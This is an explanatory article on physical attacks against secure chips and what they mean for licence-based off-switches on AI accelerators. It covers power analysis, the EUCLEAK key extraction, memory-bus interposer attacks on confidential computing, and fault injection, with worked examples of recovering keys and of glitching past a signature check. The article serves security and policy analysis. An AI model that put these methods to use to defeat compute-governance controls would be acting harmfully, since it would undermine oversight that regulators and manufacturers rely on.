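# Physical attacks on secure chips and what they mean for hardware off-switches on AI compute

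## What is a secure chip, and what is a hardware off-switch for AI compute?

A secure chip is a computer chip, or part of one, that keeps secrets from the person who holds it and enforces rules on how that person can use it. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* gives the chips in bank cards, phone SIMs, pay-television decoders and printer cartridges as examples. Accelerators are processors built for AI workloads, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. A hardware off-switch would use the same kind of protection to stop an accelerator from doing useful work unless it has current authorisation from someone other than its owner, perhaps a government agency or the manufacturer. The press usually calls this a "kill switch".

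People who want to govern AI look to chips because they are hard to copy. Data and algorithms spread easily around the world, but a data-centre accelerator is a physical object that only a handful of companies can design and make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would affect few other chips.

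Most computer security is designed to stop remote attackers, but a secure chip must also resist an attacker who may own the device and can keep it in a laboratory for as long as the work takes. Pay-television companies have faced this problem for decades from pirates who cloned their cards. According to Anderson, many devices on the market are insecure, but the best cryptographic modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack and can be defeated only through bad software or insecure equipment around them.

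### From silicon to package

The working part of a chip is the die, a piece of silicon usually less than a millimetre thick. Its transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, occupy a very thin layer at one face. The factory builds the wiring on top of them in layers of metal, ten or more on an advanced chip, separated by insulator and joined by short vertical connections. The wires closest to the transistors are the finest, a few tens of nanometres wide or less. Those at the top are much thicker and mostly distribute power. A hard coating seals the stack, and a package protects the die and connects it to a circuit board.

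Every bit a chip handles exists somewhere in this structure, as a voltage on a wire or a charge in a memory cell. Cryptography protects a message travelling between two machines, but inside the chip, a person with the right instrument may be able to observe or disturb the voltages and charges that represent a secret.

In a typical smartcard, the die is a few square millimetres in area and sits under a blob of resin with its wiring facing up. Fine bond wires run from its edge to the gold contacts on the card. Someone who removes the resin therefore sees the top metal layer first, and has to get through the chip's wiring to reach the transistors.

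An accelerator is mounted face down. In flip-chip packaging, the manufacturer turns the die over and joins its wired face to the package through thousands of solder bumps, which leaves the bare back of the silicon facing the cooler. Once the cooler and any lid are removed, only silicon lies between an observer and the transistors, and silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. A protective mesh in the top metal layers, a common smartcard defence, would not block this view because it would be on the other side of the transistors.

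AI accelerators are also much larger than smartcards and use far more power. NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has about 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres and can draw 700 watts, while a smartcard draws milliwatts. Stacks of memory dies, joined by vertical connections through the silicon, sit next to the processor and connect to it through a slab of fine wiring called an interposer. Data in that memory is inside the package but outside the processor die. Much of the published work on physical attacks concerns small chips, and its results may not apply to accelerators, which could be easier or harder to attack.

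### Keys, signatures and secure boot

A key is a number that controls a cryptographic operation, long enough that nobody can find it by guessing. In a digital signature scheme keys come in pairs. The private key turns a message into a signature, and the matching public key checks it:

verify(public key, message, signature) = accept or reject

If one bit of the message changes, the signature check fails. Anyone may have the public key, because it doesn't help them make new signatures.

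Secure boot uses signatures to control which software a chip runs. When the chip powers on, it starts with a short program that the factory fixed permanently in its circuits. This program loads the next piece of software from outside the chip, checks its signature against a stored public key (or a stored fingerprint of that key), and runs it only if the check succeeds. Each piece of software then checks the next in the same way, but nothing checks the first program. That program, the stored key and the circuits that do the comparing are part of the root of trust, the small part of the chip whose correct behaviour every later check depends on.

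Attestation works in the opposite direction. The chip signs a statement about its identity or software with its own private key, and a remote verifier checks the signature. The verifier normally sends a nonce, a number used only once, for the chip to include in the signed statement. Otherwise the owner could record one valid statement and keep replaying it.

Secure boot and attestation need different kinds of protection. For secure boot, the chip stores a public key and uses it to check software. An attacker can defeat this check by replacing the key or making it pass when it should fail, but gains nothing by reading the key. For attestation, the chip stores a private key, and anyone who reads it can sign statements in the chip's name from any computer.

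A chip has only a few places to keep a secret while the power is off:

- Read-only memory has its contents laid down in the manufacturing pattern, so every chip of the design carries the same ones. It suits start-up code and is a poor home for a secret.
- Fuses and antifuses are one-time cells that the maker can set differently on each chip. A current breaks a thin link in a fuse; in an antifuse a voltage permanently breaks down a thin insulator.
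- Flash memory holds trapped charge and allows rewriting. The most advanced manufacturing processes generally do not offer it on the same die as the processor.
- Static memory with a battery loses its contents when the power goes, which helps if the designer wants a secret to vanish quickly.
- A physically unclonable function stores no key at all. It derives one at each start-up from random manufacturing differences between transistors.

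The lack of on-die flash makes an off-switch harder to build, because the switch may need to keep a record of how much of its allowance the chip has used, even when the power is cut. Fuses can store that record, but each fuse can be changed only once.

### Permission that runs out

An owner can defeat the obvious kind of off-switch, a receiver that waits for an "off" command, by disconnecting the machine from the network or putting it in a shielded room. The chip keeps working if it never receives the command.

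Proposals for AI chips therefore tend to reverse the logic, so that the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A dead-man's switch on a train works the same way, applying the brakes if the driver stops pressing a pedal or responding to prompts. The chip's permission is a licence, a signed message that lets it run for a limited time or number of operations. O'Gara and colleagues call the general idea offline licensing. The chip needs no permanent connection, because the owner can deliver the licence by any route. A chip hidden to avoid control would get no new licence and would stop when its current one ran out.

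In outline, the chip produces a nonce *n* and sends it out with its identity *i*. The licensor signs the message (*i*, *n*, *L*), where *L* is the allowance. The chip checks the signature with a stored public key and confirms that *i* and *n* match its own. It then runs until it has used up *L*, when it stops or slows to a uselessly low speed until a new licence arrives. Including *i* prevents the licence from working on other chips, and including *n* prevents the owner from reusing it.

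If *L* is 90 days and thieves take a chip the day after a renewal, they can use it for 89 days. A shorter *L* reduces that time, but it also makes every honest data centre more dependent on a licensor that must never go offline or lose its signing key. The chip also needs a clock that the owner cannot set back if the allowance is in days, or a meter that the owner cannot reset if it is in operations. O'Gara and colleagues include secure clocks, meters and counters among the components that such mechanisms need, and each is another possible target for attack.

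### A declared switch and a secret one

"Kill switch" can also mean a hidden function that lets a manufacturer or a government disable someone else's equipment without warning. At the end of July 2025, for example, China alleged that NVIDIA's chips contained technology for tracking and "remote shutdown", according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. NVIDIA immediately denied it.

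A secret backdoor acts when a command arrives, and it depends on the buyer not finding it. A declared off-switch acts when permission fails to arrive, and it is in the specification, so the buyer knows about it before paying and outsiders can examine the design. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* treats the two as the same and describes the proposals as controls that could disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent", a description that does not fit a published licensing scheme.

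Another of NVIDIA's objections, that built-in controls create a single point of failure, applies even to a declared off-switch. The licensor is such a point, because a thief with the signing key could license any chip, and an enemy who blocked renewals could halt a whole fleet. NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a declared means of government access. Its best-known technical flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. An off-switch could fail in the same way, leaving the chip able to compute after the control has stopped working.

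### What attackers want, and how far in they go

An attacker may want to learn a secret or change what a chip does. Changing what the chip does is often the more direct way to defeat an off-switch. If the chip checks licences with a public key, it holds nothing that would let an attacker forge one, so the attacker has to interfere with the check, the counter or the circuit that stops the chip. Secrets matter when the chip holds a private key for attestation, or when it checks licences with a shared secret key, because anyone who extracts the shared key can forge licences.

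Engineers also sort attacks by how far they intrude. Non-invasive attacks leave the package closed. In semi-invasive attacks the attacker opens the package but makes no electrical contact with the wires inside. Invasive attacks touch or alter the chip's internal structure. Both aims are possible at each depth:

| Depth | To learn a secret | To change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive | Measure a side channel, an unintended signal such as power draw or radio emission | Disturb the supply voltage or clock for an instant, causing a glitch |
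| Semi-invasive | Observe the faint light that switching transistors emit | Trigger an error with a laser pulse |
| Invasive | Touch internal wires with fine needles (microprobing) | Cut or join wires with a focused ion beam, an instrument that edits chips at the nanometre scale |

Attacks lower in the table generally cost more and are more likely to destroy the chip, though a cheap attack can still take months to develop. A government that wants to control thousands of accelerators may care less about the cost of the first successful attack than about the cost of each repeat. A class break is an attack that, once developed, works cheaply on every device of the same design. Anderson gives the example of remote car keys, where reverse engineering led to class breaks and a notable rise in car theft.

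### Who the attacker is

In 1991 IBM launched a security module called the 4753, and an accompanying white paper divided attackers into three classes that engineers still quote. Class 1, "clever outsiders", are intelligent people with limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment, who tend to exploit an existing weakness. Class 2, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialised training and experience, and often excellent instruments. Class 3, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists with ample money and the best analysis tools, and can recruit insiders. *Tamper Resistance* explains that an ordinary microcontroller is designed to stop class 1, and that the early 4753 was designed to stop class 2. IBM designed a later module, the 4758, to stop class 3.

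The scheme is dated. Each class combines skill, access and equipment, but Anderson observes that clever outsiders now rent class 3 equipment, and that class 3 has grown to include commercial competitors and university teams. A company that owns a hundred thousand accelerators would belong in class 3 for its money alone, and it could ruin many chips while learning to attack them. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection may have to withstand attackers up to and including states.

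Defenders classify devices by how they handle tampering. A tamper-resistant device makes tampering difficult. A tamper-evident device shows visible traces of it, as did the "tattle-tale containers" that once carried paper keys. A tamper-responding device detects tampering and acts on it. Navies weighted their codebooks so that they would sink if a crew facing capture threw them overboard, and engineers later tried to make devices destroy their secrets automatically. Early bank security modules ran the power for their key memory through switches on the lid, so that opening the lid erased the keys.

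Tamper evidence on its own does little to protect an off-switch. It works when somebody inspects the device and can impose a penalty, but nobody inspects a smuggled accelerator in a hidden data centre. It could be more useful under an agreement that gives inspectors access.

### Law and products in December 2026

No US law requires an off-switch, and neither would the Chip Security Act, the bill closest to passing, which is meant to catch smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching House bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed to join the annual defence bill, along with two other chip measures, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to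 Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act's chances look good because Congress passes a defence bill every year, but it was not law as of 5 December.

The Chip Security Act would require less than a kill switch. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, so that officials can verify whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism may be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site count, so a manufacturer might comply without changing the chip's hardware. Rehman,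 who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be surprise audits, which gives a smuggler time to move the evidence.

Foster wants to go further. Reuters reported an earlier plan of his for rules that would stop chips from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, in which he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. That would amount to an off-switch if the chip itself checks the licence, but not if the licence is only a legal document. Foster also said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" about the Chip Security Act's measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA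 belongs, had called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. Foster has nothing in writing, and the remark concerned tracking, which is much easier than stopping a chip against its owner's will.

NVIDIA already has a tracking product of sorts, a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence that began as an opt-in tool in December 2025. The customer installs a software agent on the host computer to report on the condition of the GPUs. NVIDIA says the agent also collects measurements from each GPU, signed on the device under the company's root of trust, and sends them to a server that compares them with expected values. The Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this attestation, but the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, supports only monitoring.

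The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes a feature that would use communication delays to indicate which country a chip is operating in. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a reply *t* milliseconds after sending a request, the reply must come from within 150 × *t* kilometres. An owner can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer as long as the chip itself sends the reply. If someone extracts the chip's private key, a different computer near the server can answer in its place.

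On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said Fleet Intelligence already covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about as many as O'Gara and colleagues say a single frontier developer uses for training, so most of the world's stock is not covered.

Fleet Intelligence cannot turn anything off. When NVIDIA announced the software, it said that Fleet Intelligence supplies read-only data and cannot modify a GPU's configuration or operation. It also repeated that its GPUs have no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking. No other manufacturer appears to have announced an accelerator that needs a renewable licence to run. However, NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips already have a root of trust and sign attestations, and many off-switch designs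 would build on both features.

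## What can be learned from a chip without opening it?

A chip that signs attestations uses its private key for every signature, and using the key has physical effects outside the package. The chip's current draw and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is handling, and its computing time may too. An attacker who records these side channels can often work out the key. If the chip keeps data in separate memory chips, the attacker can also monitor the traffic between them.

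### Why computation leaks

A chip represents a 1 as a wire at the supply voltage and a 0 as a wire at zero volts. A transistor raises a wire from 0 to 1 by letting charge flow onto it from the power supply. A wire that keeps its value needs almost no new charge. The current at a given moment therefore depends on how many wires are changing, which depends on the data. The changing current also produces a changing magnetic field, which a small coil close to the chip can pick up.

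The supply current reflects everything the chip is doing, whereas a coil responds mostly to the circuits nearest to it. That difference matters for accelerators because a circuit that signs attestations would account for a tiny part of an H100's 700 watts. An owner can make that circuit's signal easier to detect by leaving the rest of the chip idle, requesting the same operation repeatedly, and averaging the recordings. Averaging 10,000 recordings makes random noise about 100 times smaller.

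Shielding and filtering weaken the signal. According to *Tamper Resistance*, IBM put solid aluminium around the circuits of its 4758 security module and filtered the power supply to block signals at the frequencies of the internal computation. The aluminium sat inside the tamper-sensing membrane so that an attacker could not cut a slot in it that would act as an antenna.

### Differential power analysis

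A single power recording rarely shows a key directly. In 1999 Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published differential power analysis, a method that finds the key statistically from many recordings. The attacker guesses a small part of the key, predicts how the power would vary for each guess, and picks the guess whose predictions best fit the measurements. The example here compares predictions with measurements by correlation, a refinement from 2004.

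Suppose one step of a cipher takes a known 3-bit input *p* and combines it with three secret key bits *K* by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which flips each bit of *p* where *K* has a 1. The step then looks up the result in a public table *S*:

*y* = *S*(*p* ⊕ *K*)

| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S*(*x*) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Number of 1s in *S*(*x*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

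Suppose also that the chip draws 10 units of power plus one more for each 1 in *y*, and that random noise blurs the reading. The real key is 5, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker runs the step once for each input, measuring the power each time, then calculates how many 1s *y* would contain for each guess at the key. For input 1 and a guess of 5, for example, 1 ⊕ 5 = 4 and *S*(4) = 7, which is 111 in binary, so the prediction is three 1s. The table gives the measurements with the predictions for two of the eight guesses.

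| Input *p* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Predicted 1s if *K* = 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted 1s if *K* = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Correlation measures how closely two rows rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship. The guess *K* = 5 has a correlation of 0.95 with the measurements. The next highest is 0.30, for *K* = 2, and the other six guesses fall between −0.63 and 0.13. The attacker concludes that the key is 5.

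This works on real ciphers because the attacker can recover the key in pieces. The standard cipher AES can use a 128-bit key, which is far too long to guess whole. But its first step handles the key as 16 separate bytes, each with 256 possible values, so the attacker needs to test only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, all against the same recordings. Real measurements are much noisier than these, and halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of recordings needed. Designers can also use masking, which mixes secret values with fresh random numbers so that no single value on the chip depends on the key alone.

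### EUCLEAK

Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found a different kind of leak in some of the most carefully tested chips on the market. In *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), he extracted the private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small USB device that people use to log in to online accounts. The YubiKey uses a secure chip and cryptographic software from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips.

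The YubiKey proves its identity with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. To sign a message with the numerical fingerprint *h*, the chip picks a fresh random number *k*, derives a number *r* from it, and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the private key and *N* is a public constant. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Cryptographers call *k* a nonce, but unlike the nonce in a licence it has to stay secret, because anyone who learns it for a single signature can rearrange the formula and compute the private key:

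*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *N*

Infineon's software computed *k*⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which works through a series of divisions. The divisions took different amounts of time for different numbers, and a coil over the chip showed where each one began and ended. As a precaution, the software first multiplied *k* by a random 32-bit number, so the timing revealed only the product. But a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

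The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, during which the affected chips and software went through about 80 security evaluations at the two highest levels. Roche needed only a few minutes of measurements, but had to open the YubiKey's plastic case to reach the chip. The computation afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche estimates that better engineering would bring it below one hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus about €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that Roche thinks was unnecessary. NinjaLab's 2021 attack on an older NXP chip, in Google's Titan security key, took about ten hours of access.

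These figures leave out the two years Roche spent developing the attack. Nobody can choose or read the private key inside a YubiKey, so Roche first studied a programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip. On that card Roche could load known keys and watch the chip verify signatures. Verification uses no secret, so developers may leave out protections there to save time, and Roche used it to learn how the software worked. An attacker could do the same with an accelerator that uses the same software to verify licences and sign attestations.

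Infineon confirmed in July 2024 that it had a tested patch, and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already switched to different cryptographic software in May. Owners of older YubiKeys cannot update them. According to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*, the affected products also included the YubiHSM 2, a small security module in which organisations keep signing keys. A licensor for an off-switch would need a similar device to hold the key that signs every licence, and an insider with a few minutes' access to a vulnerable one might be able to copy that key.

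### Listening between processor and memory

A server's main memory sits on separate modules that plug into the motherboard, so data passes between the modules and the processor over exposed wires. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, can record or alter the signals.

Processor makers encrypt this traffic as part of confidential computing, which is meant to keep a customer's data secret even from the cloud company running the server. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. NVIDIA Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs. All of them use attestation to convince a remote customer that the protection is on.

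In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker could learn what a protected program was doing even when its data was encrypted, because the processor still sent memory addresses unencrypted and their pattern revealed the program's activity. The cited cost of the equipment for such an attack was around $170,000, but three studies in 2025 brought the cost down to $1,000 or less.

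Attackers exploited a weakness in how recent server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the result directly, but can recognise it when it appears again. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted this by varying the encryption on every write. Intel gave up that protection on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

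WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a passive interposer on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. In its reply, Intel (2025) says the researchers built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to the original data, and that this method can expose SGX attestation keys.

Much the same team then built TEE.fail for DDR5, the current generation. Signing software often processes the secret number *k* a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to pick an entry from a table in memory. Chuang and colleagues made a dictionary of the encrypted table entries, recognised which ones the program fetched, and read off *k* piece by piece. They needed only one signature to recover the key used to certify an Intel processor's attestations. They could then sign SGX or TDX attestations for software that had no protection. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted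 signing keys from a protected virtual machine, despite a newer AMD feature that hides the encrypted data from other software.

Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's protection indirectly, through the Intel processor. A customer who checks a GPU's attestation also has to trust the virtual machine that passes it on, and that trust rests on the Intel or AMD processor. With a forged Intel attestation, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running the customer's work without protection. They did not report extracting a key from a GPU. An H100's memory is inside the package, where an interposer in a motherboard slot cannot reach it.

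Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, altered the signals instead of only recording them. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the start-up checks, and then redirects some memory addresses to places the attacker controls. On Intel machines, this let the researchers read and write SGX's protected memory. The attack also compromised AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven says the hardware costs less than €50.

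### The 2026 follow-up

The technique behind Battering RAM is impractical on DDR5, so for a year the only interposer attacks on current servers were passive. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an active one. Its interposer makes a memory module discard a write and prevents the processor from detecting the failure. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because the encryption does not check that data is up to date, a property engineers call freshness.

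DDRop can forge an attestation without extracting a key. When a protected virtual machine starts under Intel's TDX, the processor records a fingerprint of its software. De Meulemeester and colleagues launched their own virtual machine, replaced its fingerprint with that of a trusted one, and requested an attestation. The processor signed the false attestation with its real key. The forgery works even in the stronger memory-integrity mode that Intel had recommended as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

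| Attack | Memory | Method | Protections affected | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records traffic | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA Confidential Computing | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 |

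The WireTap figure is the top of the range in Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). The DDRop figure is the cost of parts per system when building ten, and excludes development and assembly. Development is the most expensive part, but Battering RAM and DDRop both publish their designs, so the next attacker doesn't have to repeat it. The attacker still needs control of the server's system software as well as brief access to the hardware. A visiting technician would find it hard to get that control, but the server's owner already has it.

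Attackers can sometimes extract an attestation secret using only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which recovered the seed used to derive their attestation keys. The attack exploited a firmware flaw to take over the processor's built-in security controller, then took advantage of weak access controls to read the seed from the fuses.

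### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute the 2025 results. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks, as it had said in 2021, and that it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the DDR5 attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no fix, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD has nonetheless offered updates against a different attack that requires physical access, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considers that attack out of scope too.

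Fully fixing the interposer attacks requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the low-level software inside a processor. In the meantime, some services have started checking that a server is in a trusted data centre, or accepting only specific processors they know are in secure places.

The makers' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who lose little from these attacks if they trust the cloud company to keep strangers away from its servers. But it doesn't help the designer of an off-switch, because the person who guards the building may be the one who wants to defeat the switch. The location checks have the same limitation unless someone other than the owner controls access to the site. An off-switch that relied on today's confidential computing to protect its keys or attestations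 would need protection that the makers say their products do not provide.

### Chips with no secret to steal

All of these attacks either extract a secret or tamper with data outside the processor, and none of them changes a circuit. An off-switch that checks licences with only a public key has no secret to extract. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one such proposal, which puts the public keys in read-only memory in thousands of small security blocks. Eavesdropping on those blocks, for however long, would not keep the chip running after its licence ran out.

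The protection depends on keeping everything that matters inside the chip. If an off-switch kept its record of used allowance in external memory and couldn't check that the record was current, an attacker could block updates to the record so that the allowance never ran out.

Side channels can also help with other attacks. Even if a power recording reveals no secret, it may show when a chip checks a signature, which would help an attacker time a brief disturbance that might make the check go wrong.

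## How do injected faults defeat security checks?

A fault attack briefly disturbs a running chip so that it stores a wrong value and carries on. If a security check uses that value, the check may pass when it should fail. This works even on a chip that holds no secrets.

### Why a disturbed circuit stores a wrong value

A clock signal divides a chip's work into steps. Small storage cells called flip-flops hold the current values. Between one clock tick and the next, those values pass through logic gates that compute new ones, and at the next tick the flip-flops store whatever has reached their inputs. The new values have to arrive in time:

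clock period ≥ time through the logic + setup time

The setup time is the interval before a clock tick during which an input has to hold steady. On a chip with a 150 MHz clock, a tick comes every 6.7 nanoseconds. Suppose the slowest route through the logic needs 5.5 nanoseconds, including setup. Transistors switch more slowly when the supply voltage falls, and a dip that slows them by 30% stretches the 5.5 nanoseconds to about 7.2. The result then arrives after the tick, and the flip-flop stores an old or half-finished value. When the voltage recovers, the chip works normally but still holds the wrong value.

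An irregular clock has the same effect because the tick comes too early. *SoK*, a survey of fault attacks (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), cites experiments in which clock and voltage glitches produced identical faults.

In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker sends a burst of current through a small coil above the chip, which induces voltages in the chip's wiring. These voltages can delay signals, as a voltage dip does, or interfere with the flip-flops while they are storing a value. Liu and colleagues report that both can happen in the same attack.

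A laser of a suitable wavelength works more directly, by freeing electrons in the silicon. The resulting current can change the voltage on a wire or flip a stored bit.

| Method | Precision | Equipment cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Affects everything on the same supply | $50–600 | A supply connection on the circuit board; the package stays closed |
| Clock glitch | Affects the whole chip, but can pick out a single clock cycle | $50–600 | An external clock input; the package stays closed |
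| Electromagnetic pulse | Affects one region of the chip | $4,000 to over $10,000 | A coil close to the chip; the package usually stays closed |
| Laser pulse | Can flip a single bit on some chips | $500 to over $50,000 | An opened package |

Liu and colleagues estimated the costs, mostly from retail prices, and researchers have built cheaper electromagnetic probes themselves. An attacker cannot glitch the clock from outside if the chip generates its own clock (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018, *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*).

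Only well-funded laboratories used to be able to inject faults with lasers. According to *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*, a Finnish security company has published a design that anyone can build for about $500, whereas laboratory equipment can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. An accelerator's flip-chip mounting also makes its transistors easier to reach with a laser.

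An accelerator's small transistors make precise laser attacks harder. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment that flipped individual bits on chips made with 45-nanometre technology, with some limitations. The near-infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about a micrometre, and an ordinary lens cannot focus it to a spot much smaller than that. On a current accelerator, such a spot covers many transistors. This imprecision may not matter to an attacker who only needs a check to go wrong.

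### How one skipped instruction defeats a signature check

Nobody can follow a disturbance through billions of transistors, so engineers use a fault model, a simplified assumption about what the disturbance does to a program. Three common models are:

- **Skipped instruction:** the processor fails to carry out one instruction and continues with the next.
- **Corrupted read:** a value arrives from memory with the wrong contents.
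- **Flipped bit:** a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse.

The same physical error can have different effects depending on what the processor is doing. In an example from Yuce and colleagues, a flipped bit during an addition may change one bit of the answer, but a flipped bit while the processor is computing a memory address can make it fetch an unrelated piece of data.

A chip that checks a signature before running software, or before accepting a licence, does something like this:

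```
valid = verify(public_key, message, signature)
if not valid:
    stop()
run()
```

The processor carries out the `if` line as a comparison followed by a jump to `stop()`. Suppose an attacker supplies a false signature. `verify` correctly returns "false", but if a glitch makes the processor skip the jump, it continues to `run()`. A flipped bit could do the same by changing `valid` from 0 to 1, and a corrupted read could replace the public key with a different one. None of these faults requires the attacker to break the cryptography.

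Programmers can repeat the comparison and represent "true" and "false" with long patterns that differ in many bits. They then have to inspect the machine code, because the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, may remove the second comparison as unnecessary.

A low success rate may be enough for the attacker. A chip usually performs its secure boot check only when it starts, so one success lasts until the next restart. With an off-switch, one success might last for a whole licence period. An attacker who can make the chip accept a forged licence can also write a larger allowance into it, unless the hardware limits how much any licence can grant.

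### One faulty signature can reveal a key

Faults can also extract secrets, sometimes with remarkably little effort. The best-known case concerns RSA, a widely used signature scheme. An RSA key starts with two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. Their product *N* is public, and anyone who can split *N* back into *p* and *q* can calculate the private key *d*. The signature on a message *x* is

*S* = *x*ᵈ mod *N*

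and anyone can check it with the public number *e*, because *S*ᵉ mod *N* = *x*.

Most RSA software calculates *S*₁ = *x*ᵈ mod *p* and *S*₂ = *x*ᵈ mod *q* separately, then combines them into *S* using the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. This is about four times faster than calculating *S* directly. But a single error in this shortcut can reveal the key, as Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), an expanded version of a 1997 paper.

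Suppose a fault spoils *S*₁ but leaves *S*₂ correct. The faulty signature *F* then has the right remainder when divided by *q* and the wrong one when divided by *p*. As a result, *F*ᵉ − *x* is a multiple of *q* but not of *p*, so the only prime it shares with *N* is *q*:

*q* = gcd(*F*ᵉ − *x*, *N*)

Here gcd means the greatest common divisor, which a computer can find almost instantly even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

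The attack can be worked by hand with small primes. If *p* = 11 and *q* = 17, then *N* = 187, and the exponents can be *e* = 3 and *d* = 107. To sign *x* = 5, the chip calculates *S*₁ = 3 and *S*₂ = 11 and combines them into the correct signature, 113. If a fault flips one bit of *S*₁, changing 3 (binary 011) to 7 (binary 111), the chip combines 7 and 11 and produces 62 instead. The attacker computes 62³ mod 187 = 90, subtracts 5 to get 85, and finds that gcd(85, 187) = 17, which is *q*. Dividing 187 by 17 gives *p*.

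The original attack compared a faulty signature with a correct one on the same message. This version, an improvement by the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra, needs only the faulty signature and the full message. Any error in *S*₁ will do, so the attacker doesn't have to control what the fault changes. RSA software that avoids the shortcut is harder to attack. Boneh and colleagues estimated that recovering a 1,024-bit key from it would take around 1,000 faulty signatures.

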